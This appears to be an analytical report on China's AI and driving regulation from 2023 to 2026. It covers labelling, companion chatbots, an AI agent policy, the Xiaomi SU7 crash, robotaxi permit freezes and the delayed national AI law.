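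China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reported in October that enforcement had intensified during the year, partly because of the labelling requirements. Penalties for companies that hadn't paid for labels would make competition fairer for those that had.

Labels can protect people from fraud, which was one reason for the earlier rules on deepfakes. They also make it easier for the authorities to track AI-generated content across the internet, and the Carnegie Endowment history interprets them as part of an effort to centralise control over what AI produces. Labelling costs a company the same whether officials use the labels to find fraudsters or people who write satire.

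### Companion chatbots

In December 2025 the government published draft rules for AI services that imitate human company, such as MiniMax's popular companion app Xingye. The draft barred these services from having "design goals of replacing social interaction". It also required companies to create emotional profiles of users and intervene when someone showed signs of self-harm, The Star reported.

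The draft, from the end of 2025, reversed two decisions from 2023. The Interim Measures had protected only minors from becoming dependent on chatbots, while the draft would also protect adults. In April 2023 the CAC had proposed banning companies from profiling people based on what they typed, but the draft would require a particularly intimate form of profiling.

The second reversal is justified, because a company can't help a suicidal user without noticing their distress. But the profiles would also record people's loneliness, fear and anger. A company might use them to keep customers talking longer, and Chinese authorities can demand data from companies. A safety rule like this needs to limit what else anyone may do with the information.

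The draft also required companies to train companion chatbots only on government-approved information, much like the demand on training data that regulators had abandoned in 2023. Analysts again thought this would be technically difficult. It would presumably also make the chatbots' conversation stilted.

The final measures followed in 2026. The notice telling users that they are talking to a machine is easy to build, but the extra protection for the elderly is harder because a company has to work out which users are old and then recognise when an ordinary conversation has become harmful.

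Companion services now also go through the filing system. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted one service for human-like interaction among the 133 that completed filing in September and October 2026. That is a very low count for such a popular kind of product, though existing companion apps may have filed earlier as ordinary chatbots.

Unlike a rule against fraud, a rule against dependence is meant to reduce some kinds of use. If it works, lonely people spend less time with companion apps and the companies earn less. Parents may then trust the industry more, and the government may avoid a scandal that would lead to a ban. But the rule's direct effect is to slow the companion app business, which many people would consider a good thing.

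### Agents

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the NDRC and MIIT published a policy document on AI agents whose title refers to both "standardized application" and "innovative development". The CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) says the document was needed because agents act with little supervision and have extensive access to a user's device, so they may leak private information, take unauthorised actions or get out of control.

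The same agencies want people to use agents much more. The document implements a plan from August 2025 under which more than 70 percent of relevant users should adopt agents and other new AI products by 2027. Officials say they want development and security to reinforce each other. They also want safety built in at every stage from research to marketing, which goes beyond the Interim Measures' focus on services already open to the public.

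In the Chinese system, "opinions" usually set out policy and leave penalties to other rules. A company therefore can't treat the document as a list of legal requirements, but it can use it to guess what later rules will contain. To deal with the risks the CAC mentions, a company would probably have to restrict which files and accounts an agent can open, ask the user before the agent does anything irreversible, and provide a reliable way to stop it.

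Ding Xuexiang's comparison with a car's brakes fits well here, because more banks might let agents move money if rules led developers to build reliable limits on what an agent can do. Too little time has passed since May to know whether that will happen.

Local officials who have to meet the 70 percent adoption target on time may count agents that nobody uses or approve unsafe ones. The rising adoption figure would then look like proof that development and security reinforce each other, even though officials had put development first.

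### Safety, politics and the growth argument

Some of these rules would make sense in almost any country. Protection for suicidal users, limits on an agent's permissions and labels that expose a fake video call address harms that ordinary people want to avoid. The privacy rules do too, where officials enforce them. The blocked-keyword lists and the requirement to uphold "core socialist values" mainly protect the Party.

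The filing process serves both safety and censorship, but so far China has used it largely for censorship. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed all expected officials to put political and other forbidden content first. Because officials can examine a model before launch, they could in principle also test whether it helps people make weapons or is easy to manipulate. Much of what a serious safety test would need is therefore already in place.

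The argument that regulation helps the industry grow is strongest for safety rules that make cautious customers willing to buy. It is weaker for companion apps, where the rules may be intended to reduce use. For political controls, it depends almost entirely on how the state behaves. Censorship doesn't make a chatbot more useful, but it benefits the developer if it persuades the CAC to let the chatbot go online.

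Chinese leaders may have become somewhat less worried about chatbots giving forbidden answers. The Carnegie Endowment history points out that a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer is less dangerous to the Party than a social media post shared by millions. If officials accept this reasoning, they could relax the tests without losing much control. Companies would then spend less on compliance, and the saving would roughly measure what the stricter tests had cost.

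Until then, any judgment of the political controls depends on what they are compared with. The filing system has clearly helped the industry more than a ban on public chatbots would have. But the political tests in it have almost certainly slowed companies down, because without them companies would have had to write fewer questions, block fewer answers and go through fewer rounds of approval.

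## Assisted driving after the Xiaomi crash of March 2025

Rules for cars have little to do with political speech, so they show more clearly than chatbot rules how safety regulation affects an industry. They also test the last of the official argument's five premises, that early rules prevent a crisis that would lead to harsher rules. China had such a crisis on 29 March 2025, when three university students died in a Xiaomi electric car after using its assisted-driving mode.

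### Who is driving

Engineers sort driving automation into levels. At level 2 (assisted driving), software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the human must watch the road the whole time. At level 3 (conditional automation), the car drives itself in set conditions, such as a traffic jam on a highway, and the human must be ready to take over when the car signals (Li 2025, *China approves first Level 3 vehicles*). At level 4, the car needs no human to intervene where it operates, so it can work as a driverless taxi.

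Drivers can easily mistake a good level 2 system for level 3. If it drives well for an hour, the driver has little to do and may stop paying attention, although she is still legally responsible. Every system on sale in China in March 2025 was level 2 or lower, according to TechNode (2025).

Advertising made the confusion worse. Caixin Global's *China's 'Universal Intelligent Driving' Leap Faces Backlash* (2025) describes how aggressive marketing of "intelligent driving" early that year blurred the line between assistance and autonomy. The Wire China reported that a day after the carmaker BYD launched its God's Eye system, Richard Yu of Huawei, which also develops driving systems, said that passable autonomous driving was a long way from safe and reliable autonomous driving.

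### The last three seconds

Most of what the public knows about the crash comes from Xiaomi, which published a timeline and gave its driving data to the police. The car, an SU7 sedan, was going 116 km/h at night on an expressway in Anhui province. It was using navigation-assisted driving, the most advanced kind of level 2 system, which the industry calls "Navigate on Autopilot" or NOA. Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* reports that roadworks had closed part of the road and drivers had to cross into the opposite lane.

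At 10:44:24 p.m. the system warned of an obstacle and began to brake. One second later the driver took over, turned the wheel 22 degrees left and applied 31 percent brake pressure. After another second she was braking slightly harder and steering slightly right, according to the timeline in Carscoops. The car then hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h and caught fire.

The warning came no more than three seconds before the impact. At 116 km/h, or about 32 metres a second, that left less than 100 metres before the barrier. TechNode cites an American average of 2.3 seconds for responding to an urgent alert. By Xiaomi's account, the driver reacted faster than that but still could not stop in time. TechNode also cites Chinese guidelines from September 2024 that recommended at least 10 seconds for a handover.

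This cheaper version of the SU7 had no lidar, a laser sensor that detects the shape of objects in the dark better than cameras do. Its separate emergency braking system didn't help because Xiaomi had designed it to brake for other vehicles, not for cones, barriers or guardrails. But Xiaomi said the driver had been slightly distracted and had taken her hands off the wheel at some point in the previous eight minutes.

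The timeline doesn't show whether a better system would have detected the barrier sooner, or whether the occupants could have escaped the fire. One victim's father said the police had told him that the key failed to unlock the doors. Xiaomi replied that the doors had mechanical release handles inside, but could not confirm that the doors had opened. The official investigation was still open in May, according to The Standard's *Xiaomis new EV orders slump in China as consumer backlash grows*.

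### What the regulators did

Some of the rules people associate with the crash predate it. MIIT, the industry ministry, began drafting a mandatory standard for assisted driving in 2024. In February 2025 it told carmakers to report software updates to the authorities before sending them to cars, and to get approval for major changes. S&P Global's *China mandates regulatory approval for EV over-the-air updates* explains that the ministry wanted to stop companies from using updates to hide defects.

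On 16 April 2025, 18 days after the crash, MIIT met nearly 60 representatives of carmakers and barred them from using "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" to advertise assistance features, according to a transcript seen by Reuters (Insurance Journal, 2025). The ministry's public statement was milder and left out the banned terms, so carmakers that hadn't attended had to learn of them from the leaked transcript. The statement told companies to test their systems rigorously, explain the limits and not exaggerate (Xiao, 2025, *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features*).

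The police had warned two days earlier that, under existing advertising rules, false claims about assisted driving could bring fines of five to ten times the cost of the advertisement, according to Energy Connects' *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash*. In August, regulators published draft requirements on recalls, software updates, marketing and driver-monitoring systems, and accepted comments until 15 September, CGTN (2025) reported.

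The delay to level 3 probably cost more. Carmakers had expected the government to approve some of these systems in 2025 and had started preparing to mass-produce the cars, but regulators slowed down after the crash, according to The Star. Huawei, GAC and Zeekr were among the companies that had hoped to launch level 3 features that year.

MIIT approved two models on 15 December 2025, Changan's Deepal SL03 and BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S. *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs* (Wu, 2025) reported that they could drive themselves only in congested traffic on certain highways and expressways, without changing lanes. The Deepal was limited to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the Arcfox to 80 km/h in Beijing. *China greenlights Level 3 autonomous driving for Changan and BAIC EVs* (Tarantas News, 2025) reported that the carmakers' own ride-hailing businesses would run the cars. Beijing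 issued the first licence plates, to three cars, on 23 December.

The mandatory standards followed in 2026. The standard for assisted driving was announced in July and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-assisted systems, which will undergo track tests, road tests and document reviews, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). Carmakers must also record driving data and train users.

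A separate standard for levels 3 and 4 takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a voluntary one from 2024. Cheng Yu (2026) reported in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* that a level 3 car will have to check whether its driver can take over, and that the manufacturer will have to explain the system's limits in manuals and on the car's displays.

Regulators also began drafting rules for door handles after the crash. In October 2025 another SU7 driver died when bystanders couldn't open the doors of his burning car, and China has since required mechanical exterior handles on new vehicles by 2027, according to Caixin Global (2026).

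By late 2026 approvals had resumed. Volkswagen received a permit in October to test level 3 cars in Hefei, and MIIT said it was working on a second batch of pilot approvals (Global Times, *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows*, 2026). In early December BYD announced a permit for level 3 tests at up to 120 km/h (TechNode, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*, 2026), slightly faster than the Xiaomi was going.

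### Sales and trust

Xiaomi's SU7 orders fell from 83,400 in March 2025 to 35,600 in April, according to Citi figures in Fortune (2025). March had been unusually good, so February's 53,000 may be a fairer comparison, which makes the fall about a third. Retail sales fell only from 29,200 to 27,200, probably because many buyers were collecting cars they had ordered earlier.

The crash and the publicity around it explain this drop better than the rules do, because limits on advertising came only in mid-April and didn't stop anyone from buying a car. Deutsche Bank also blamed a dispute over a carbon-fibre hood, but Xiaomi apologised for that in May. Xiaomi's share price is an even worse guide to the rules' effect. The shares fell a further 21 percent on 7 April, but the whole Hong Kong market fell about 13 percent that day because of the trade war with the United States.

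Xiaomi also postponed the debut of its first SUV, the YU7, which missed the Shanghai motor show in April. When the YU7 launched on 26 June, Xiaomi took 289,000 orders in an hour, according to Fortune's *Xiaomi shares surge after new SUV gets 289,000 orders in an hour* (2025). Demand had recovered within three months, before regulators published the August draft or either mandatory standard, so those rules can't have restored buyers' confidence. The ministry's quick response in April may have helped a little.

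Assisted driving kept spreading. In the first part of 2026, 70 percent of new passenger cars had it and more than 30 percent had navigation-assisted driving, according to MIIT figures in Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). But Sina reported that Chinese dealers sold 7.1 million cars from January to May, 19.5 percent fewer than a year earlier. The number of new cars with assisted driving therefore rose only if their share a year earlier was below about 56 percent.

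Two surveys address trust in assisted driving, but neither shows how much the crash destroyed or whether the rules rebuilt any. J.D. Power (2025) reported in July that users had become much more aware of assisted-driving features and more attentive to them, and said that trust and safety would be key to wider adoption. Regulators wanted this greater attention, but news of three deaths could have produced it without any new rules. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the carmaker Xpeng drew a similar conclusion about the importance of verified safety from a survey it commissioned in May 2026, which mostly covered Europeans but included a sample from large Chinese cities.

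### Driverless taxis

The Xiaomi crash did not stop driverless taxis. Shanghai issued eight operating permits to companies including Baidu and Pony.ai on 26 July 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services* (2025). The industry's delays had other causes. Regulators froze approvals for several months from late 2024, after residents of Wuhan protested that Baidu's taxis would take drivers' jobs.

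On 31 March 2026 more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stalled on Wuhan's streets and stranded their passengers. Regulators then stopped issuing new permits, so no company could add cars, start a new test or enter another city, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running, but their shares fell by about 2 percent on the day the news broke.

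The freeze lasted about three months. After an industry-wide safety review ended in late June, some cities gradually resumed issuing permits, and one of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. New rules had made driverless taxis possible across Shenzhen from 1 July, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026). China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) reported that Xpeng got permission in October to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou.

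As of late July, neither Baidu nor the government had explained the breakdown, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Rivals therefore lost three months of expansion without a public explanation of which fault to look for in their own cars.

This counts against the premise that early rules prevent harsher ones. Driverless taxis needed permits from the start, yet officials froze them twice. The permits made a freeze easier, since officials only had to stop issuing them. Assisted driving had looser rules, and carmakers could keep selling it even after a fatal crash. Millions of people already owned such cars, and at level 2 there is always a human driver to blame.

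A defender could answer that a three-month freeze on expansion is mild, and that without a permit system, officials might have ordered every driverless taxi off the road. That is possible. American regulators also restrict driverless taxis. California barred Waymo's from its freeways in November 2026, according to CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026).

### A brake, or rules that came too late

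MIIT says its assisted-driving standard fills a gap in the safety baseline and will help officials approve cars, check their quality and trace what happened in an accident. In saying so, it also admits that the gap existed while most new cars already had these systems. The ministry had plenty of warning. Global Times' *Fatal highway accident sparks smart driving safety debate on social media* reports that a driver in Hebei died in a Tesla in 2016, and that Tesla later acknowledged the car was in its assisted mode.

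Manufacturers now talk much like the regulators. Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder, reminded drivers in December 2025 that assisted driving is not autonomous driving, according to Pandaily's *Lei Jun Reposts Xiaomi YU7 Safety ADAS Test* (2025). After the permit freeze, WeRide said it welcomed clear, stable and predictable regulation. Companies that need official approval for their cars and updates have reason to be polite, but WeRide's wording is still revealing because the freeze was not clear, stable or predictable. Volkswagen plans to have its level 3 technology ready by 2027, when the new standard takes effect, and carmakers can plan for a published date more easily than for sudden official decisions.

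The episode was mostly a delay caused by rules that came too late, but the late rules did the assisted-driving industry little harm. Xiaomi renamed its "smart driving" feature "driving assistance", as Dao Insights reported, and sales recovered. An earlier ban on misleading names would have done just as little harm and might have made drivers more careful, though nobody can say whether it would have saved the three students who died.

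The slower approvals for level 3 held back companies whose systems had not been involved in the crash. Carmakers had prepared for a mass launch, but by the end of 2025 they had permission for only two models, in slow traffic. The crash may not explain the whole delay, since officials might have been cautious anyway.

It is harder to show that the slow start protected the market. A fatal level 3 crash in 2025 could have done more damage than the Xiaomi crash, because the car would have been driving itself with the government's approval. The slow start made such a crash less likely, but that benefit is hypothetical, and carmakers did lose a year of sales.

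### Why cars are easier to regulate than chatbots

A car crash has a time, a place and a log that records the steering angle every second. Regulators can also test whether a car stops for a concrete barrier on a track. When a lonely person becomes dependent on a companion chatbot, the harm may build up over months and have several other causes, and regulators can't reproduce it in a test. The filing process for AI services instead measures how many forbidden questions a model refuses, which is easy to count but is weak evidence that anyone is safer.

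Visible harm also changes what customers want. Car buyers know that a bad system could kill them, so a credible safety standard could plausibly win sales, which a chatbot's refusal rate could not. Such harm puts officials under pressure too, to act within weeks, as MIIT did, even if the cause is still unclear. Blame can be hard to assign even with cars, because at Level 2 the driver and the system share control. In the Xiaomi crash, three seconds of data were not enough to determine which had failed.

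## The national AI law

China has no general AI law, so cars and chatbots have separate rules. The government has planned a general law since June 2023, and the delays give some idea of the drawbacks Chinese lawmakers see in regulation.

### On the plan and off it

Each year the State Council, China's cabinet, publishes a list of the laws and regulations its ministries are working on. In the 2023 list, the government said it was preparing to submit a draft AI law to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most of China's laws. According to Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023), the aim was to regulate AI-generated content while promoting innovation.

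An entry on such a list doesn't guarantee a law. Chinese legislative plans rank projects by how ready they are. In NPC Observer's *14th NPC Standing Committee Legislative Plan*, a translation of the legislature's five-year plan, 79 of the 130 projects are bills for which conditions are "relatively ripe". The State Council listed the AI law again in 2024, still as a draft it was preparing to submit, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Akin Gump told clients in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) that the government would submit the draft that year, but it didn't.

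In March 2025 the Standing Committee said it planned to deliberate on 34 bills that year, but on AI it promised only more research, China Daily reported. Two months later the State Council dropped the draft AI law from its list and kept a general statement about legislation for AI's healthy development. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) noted that the law had not become a higher priority. In June the Standing Committee announced a motion for an AI law that would support innovation with state funding and favourable financial policies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025). Such motions come from delegates and don't oblige the legislature to pass anything.

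Officials don't appear to have explained publicly why they dropped the draft. They may have feared that a law would slow the industry, but national laws in China often take several years anyway. They kept regulating AI by other means, and adopted the labelling rules in the same month that the Standing Committee promised more research. They postponed the kind of rule that is hardest to change, since an amendment to a law has to go back to the legislature, while a ministry can revise its own measures within months.

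The law's timing doesn't fit very well with the Carnegie Endowment's account of tightening and loosening. The law was added to the plan in 2023, while regulators were relaxing their chatbot rules, and dropped a few months after DeepSeek's success had made the leadership more confident.

### One article in the Cybersecurity Law

The legislature first amended an existing law, the Cybersecurity Law. In October 2025 Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the Standing Committee's legislative affairs commission, said the revision would address new challenges from AI and promote its orderly development (Cao, 2025, *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI*). The amended law took effect on 1 January 2026.

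*Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the main paragraph of the new Article 20. The state is to support basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision. The paragraph requires nothing of companies, so on its own it costs them nothing.

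Article 20 doesn't settle developers' legal questions either, such as whether they may train a model on a novel. Zou Xuegeng, a law professor whose article Cowhig translated, praised the amendment for treating AI neither as a mere source of risk nor as a privileged field exempt from regulation, which is a fair description of its wording.

### What the scholars drafted

The government has never published a text of the law, so the best clues to what it might contain are unofficial drafts by legal scholars. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, released the first in August 2023. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is an English translation of it.

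The law would centre on a "negative list" of risky products and services, which a new National AI Office would write and update. Nobody could develop or offer anything on the list without a permit. The applicant would have to be a Chinese legal entity with a Chinese citizen in charge, and would submit a security assessment along with evidence of its staff, funding and risk management. Officials would have 10 working days to check the paperwork and 45 days to decide, with a possible extension of 10 days. That adds up to about ten weeks, so on paper a permit could be quicker than today's chatbot filing, which has no deadline and which Tech Jacks Solutions estimates takes three to six months.

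The permit would cover much more than the filing, however. The Interim Measures let a company experiment freely as long as it doesn't offer the result to the public, whereas the model law would require permission for the research itself. A developer would also have to reapply whenever technical improvements changed the risks, which could happen with every major version of a model. The office would write the list later, so no company could tell from the draft whether it would need a permit.

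The academy's second version, of April 2024, is easier on ordinary companies. Zhou Hui, one of its drafters, explained it in Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a collection of short articles by legal scholars on whether China needs an AI law. The first version required a filing for every product and service outside the negative list. The second requires one only for those with more than a certain number of users, and none for research outside the list. Zhou preferred a list to broad risk categories because unclear categories would disrupt companies' plans and raise their costs, although a list that hasn't been written has the same problem.

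Seven universities, led by the China University of Political Science and Law, published a rival proposal in March 2024, which Zhang Linghan helped draft. CSET translated it as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024). The proposal reserves the heaviest duties for "critical AI", meaning systems in critical infrastructure, systems that greatly affect people's lives, freedom or dignity, and the most capable foundation models. When a company builds a product on someone else's foundation model, the company is liable for what goes wrong, and the model's developer has only a moderate duty of care.

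Zhejiang University released the newest draft around the start of October 2026. Red Star News reported that the team spent almost half a year on it, visited more than 20 AI and internet companies and cut the text from 174 articles to 99. Sun Xiaoxia, who presented the draft's theory, argues that risk comes from a mismatch between a system's abilities, the reliability of its judgement and the task people give it. An AI model may be very good at scanning large numbers of medical images but poor at identifying rare diseases, so a hospital should use it for the first task and not rely on it for the second. Sun would move a system that performs poorly to simpler work instead of scrapping it.

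| Draft | What it offers companies | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Academy, version 1.0 (August 2023) | Public computing power, shared data, investment funds, government purchases of safe products | Permits for listed research and services; filing for all other products and services; bans on political and other content |
| Seven universities (March 2024) | Exemptions for scientific research and free open-source AI; possible relief from administrative and criminal penalties for companies that comply | Risk assessments, disclosure and emergency plans for critical AI; users' rights to information, privacy and refusal |
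| Academy, version 2.0 (April 2024) | No filing for small services; tax credits for safety spending; copyright exceptions for training; reduced liability for free open-source AI | Permits for listed research and services; safety and ethics reviews |
| Zhejiang University (October 2026) | Duties that depend on how well a system suits its task; remedies for duplicate procedures and burdens on small firms | Some uses banned outright; stricter treatment of high-impact tasks; new assessments when a system or its use changes |

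The drafters evidently believe that rules can hold companies back, because they spent much of their effort on exemptions. Caixin reported that the Zhejiang team was responding to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. The companies had an interest in complaining, and many of those the team visited were in Hangzhou, one of China's richest technology centres. But companies had already complained about overlapping procedures in 2024, when some told the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, MIIT's think tank, that they couldn't tell how the assessment of large models related to the ethics review.

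The Zhejiang draft might create a new difficulty, because companies would have trouble predicting their duties until its details are settled. It sorts systems into four levels of capability and four levels of "cognitive maturity", and tasks into three levels of impact, which makes 48 combinations. Sun acknowledges that the team still has to work out how to test cognitive maturity and how large a gap counts as a mismatch.

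### The case for waiting

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended the slow approach in a July 2026 interview with Legal Daily. He thinks China should regulate particular uses of AI first and write a single law when conditions are ripe. AI in a hospital and AI in a car raise such different problems that a law covering both could end up as a set of vague principles. Court cases and local experiments would show which rules work before the single law is written.

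Zhi said that before passing a national law, lawmakers must understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules perform. These conditions are reasonable, but he didn't say how to tell when they had been met. AI changes so fast that an opponent of legislation could say every year that lawmakers don't understand it yet. The condition about existing rules is the easiest to test, and the government could help by publishing how many companies apply to file a chatbot and how long they wait.

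Cheng Ying, of MIIT's think tank, worried more about the burden of regulation, but objected mainly to uniform duties rather than to a law itself. In the 2024 collection, Cheng called China a leading country that was still catching up, and warned that treating all AI alike could slow it further. Small companies knew little about the existing rules, so a law that treated every firm equally could favor large ones. Cheng proposed simpler filing and cheaper testing for small firms, within a law that also gave the industry money and tax relief.

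Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law agreed that there should be a law but wanted it to leave a lot out. Even China's Civil Code, which covers much more settled subjects, has many gaps for later rules to fill. Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang University complained that scholars had concentrated on preventing risks and often overlooked promoting innovation, which they thought should be the law's first aim.

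Several experts interviewed by Procuratorate Daily in October 2026 called the timing problem a "Collingridge dilemma". Early in a technology's life it is easy to regulate, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, changing course is expensive. The dilemma doesn't favour either regulating early or waiting. China waited to regulate assisted driving, and the delay did the industry little harm.

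### What the scattered rules leave open

Supporters of a law answer that waiting also does harm. Zhou Hui argued that the existing AI rules rank too low in the legal system and cover too little. A rule's rank affects how courts can use it. The Interim Measures forbid developers to infringe intellectual property when they train a model, but they are only ministry rules. Zeng Lin, a lawyer in Hangzhou, told Procuratorate Daily that a court can use them to help decide how careful a developer should have been, but not as the direct basis for deciding whether it broke copyright law. The Copyright Law itself has no provision on training AI. Some publishers now print a warning in their books that forbids using them for training, but its legal effect is uncertain.

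This uncertainty affects the data used to train Chinese models. According to Cheng, developers in China trained mostly on foreign open-source datasets in 2024, while Chinese datasets grew slowly and relied heavily on government and news websites. Copyright kept out better material, such as academic papers in the CNKI database. Cheng wanted the law to let developers use protected works without permission or payment if the use transformed the works and didn't harm the author's normal sales.

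Such a rule would help AI companies but harm authors. A law that required a licence for every book would give the companies just as much certainty, but they would welcome it much less. When developers say they want clarity about training data, they presumably want a clear rule that favours them. A study of such a law would have to separate the value of knowing the rule from the value of what it permits.

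Legal experts also disagree about liability. Cheng wanted a "safe harbour" that would let service providers avoid liability by removing unlawful content once someone reported it. Internet platforms have long relied on this defence. Pan Jingui, another law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told Procuratorate Daily that it doesn't transfer easily to generative AI. A platform passes on what its users write, but a developer helps produce the content by choosing the training data, designing the model and filtering the output. Li Shiliang, a delegate to the legislature who heads Sichuan's lawyers' association, wanted developers to face more legal responsibility. They all want a settled rule, but investors would react very differently to Cheng's rule and to Li's.

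The courts have begun to settle some of this without a new law. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI disputes. Under the opinions, creating and circulating a recognisable virtual figure from someone's face or voice without permission violates that person's rights, and damages are higher if the use is commercial. The opinions also cover accidents with self-driving cars and divide responsibility for infringements among developers, platforms and users, according to a People's Daily Online commentary. This makes a general law less urgent. Zeng likewise expected amendments to the Copyright Law and guidance from the courts to settle the copyright question, not necessarily an AI law.

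Dai Xin, a deputy dean of Peking University's law school, proposed something between a detailed code and no law. In the Legal Daily interview, Dai said a law should mainly establish which public interests everyone in the industry must take seriously, and who decides which questions and how. Dai said it should also set safety limits, leave companies room for trial and error, and show them clear ways to comply. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) published parts of the interview in English.

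Dai's proposal would address uncertainty about procedure, which exemptions don't. A company can live with strict rules if it knows which agency applies them and when it will get an answer. Companies had no such certainty during the 2026 freeze on robotaxi permits. But a law about procedure would also constrain regulators, and the agencies that would have to help draft it may not want that. The academy's proposal for a single AI office has the same political problem, because the CAC and other agencies would presumably lose power to that office.

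### The reversal of 2026

The government returned to the idea in March 2026, when the justice minister, He Rong, said that China would speed up its research on AI legislation that year. In its annual plan of 11 May, the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation for AI's healthy development, according to China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The State Council also promised rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI.

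The legislature's own plan, published the same day, was more cautious. The Standing Committee asked the responsible bodies to proceed with research and drafting, and said it would schedule a review "as circumstances allow". Plans for other legislation were more definite. For example, the State Council said it would submit an amendment to the Road Traffic Safety Law, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

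The strongest promises since then have come from the NDRC. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, said China would speed up the AI law and try to offer an approach to governance with Chinese characteristics, according to 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. He added that AI-related industries were growing more than 30 percent a year and that national computing power for AI was 2.8 times its level a year earlier. Sina reported that he compared AI to a fine horse that should run fast and steadily. He also wanted the government to monitor risks and respond to AI's effects on jobs.

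On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, also of the NDRC, promised "foundational, comprehensive" legislation to provide the main structure of China's AI law, Caixin reported. Separate laws and rules would still cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. If the government follows this plan, both sides of the debate will get part of what they want. Those who complain of scattered rules will get a general law, and those who fear a law that treats all AI alike will get narrower ones.

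The planners may now believe that a law would help growth, but the industry grew quickly without one, according to the figures Jiang gave. Fast growth could also have convinced them that companies can now handle more regulation, which would mean that they still see it as a burden. The concern about jobs suggests another motive, since a law that protects workers could be worth having even if it slowed AI down.

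Local legislation has added another reason to pass a national AI law. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI laws in 2022, and by October 2026 Jiangsu, Guangdong and at least six cities were preparing their own, according to *AI立法地方探路*, an article in the state magazine Liaowang. The drafts have much in common, including support for computing power and basic safety duties, but they differ in places. Jiangsu would require providers to explain algorithmic decisions in fields such as health care and finance when the people affected ask. Hangzhou would require an assessment of whether an algorithm is fair and explainable, and would try to stop employers from using AI as a pretext for abusive layoffs.

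Liaowang presents these local laws as trials for a national one, while Trump describes a similar variety among American states as a burden on startups. Both can be right, because a company that sells in Nanjing, Suzhou and Hangzhou has to deal with three sets of rules while lawmakers in Beijing learn from the differences. Chinese companies are more likely than American ones to get relief from differing local rules, since a national law would override them and local governments can't take Beijing to court. Local lawmakers and experts told Liaowang that questions such as liability and citizens' rights need national rules, so local laws can't replace a national one.

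By early December the government had published neither a draft nor a date for submitting one. Chinese bills normally go through up to three readings, with a period for public comment, so a national AI law is unlikely to take effect before late 2027.
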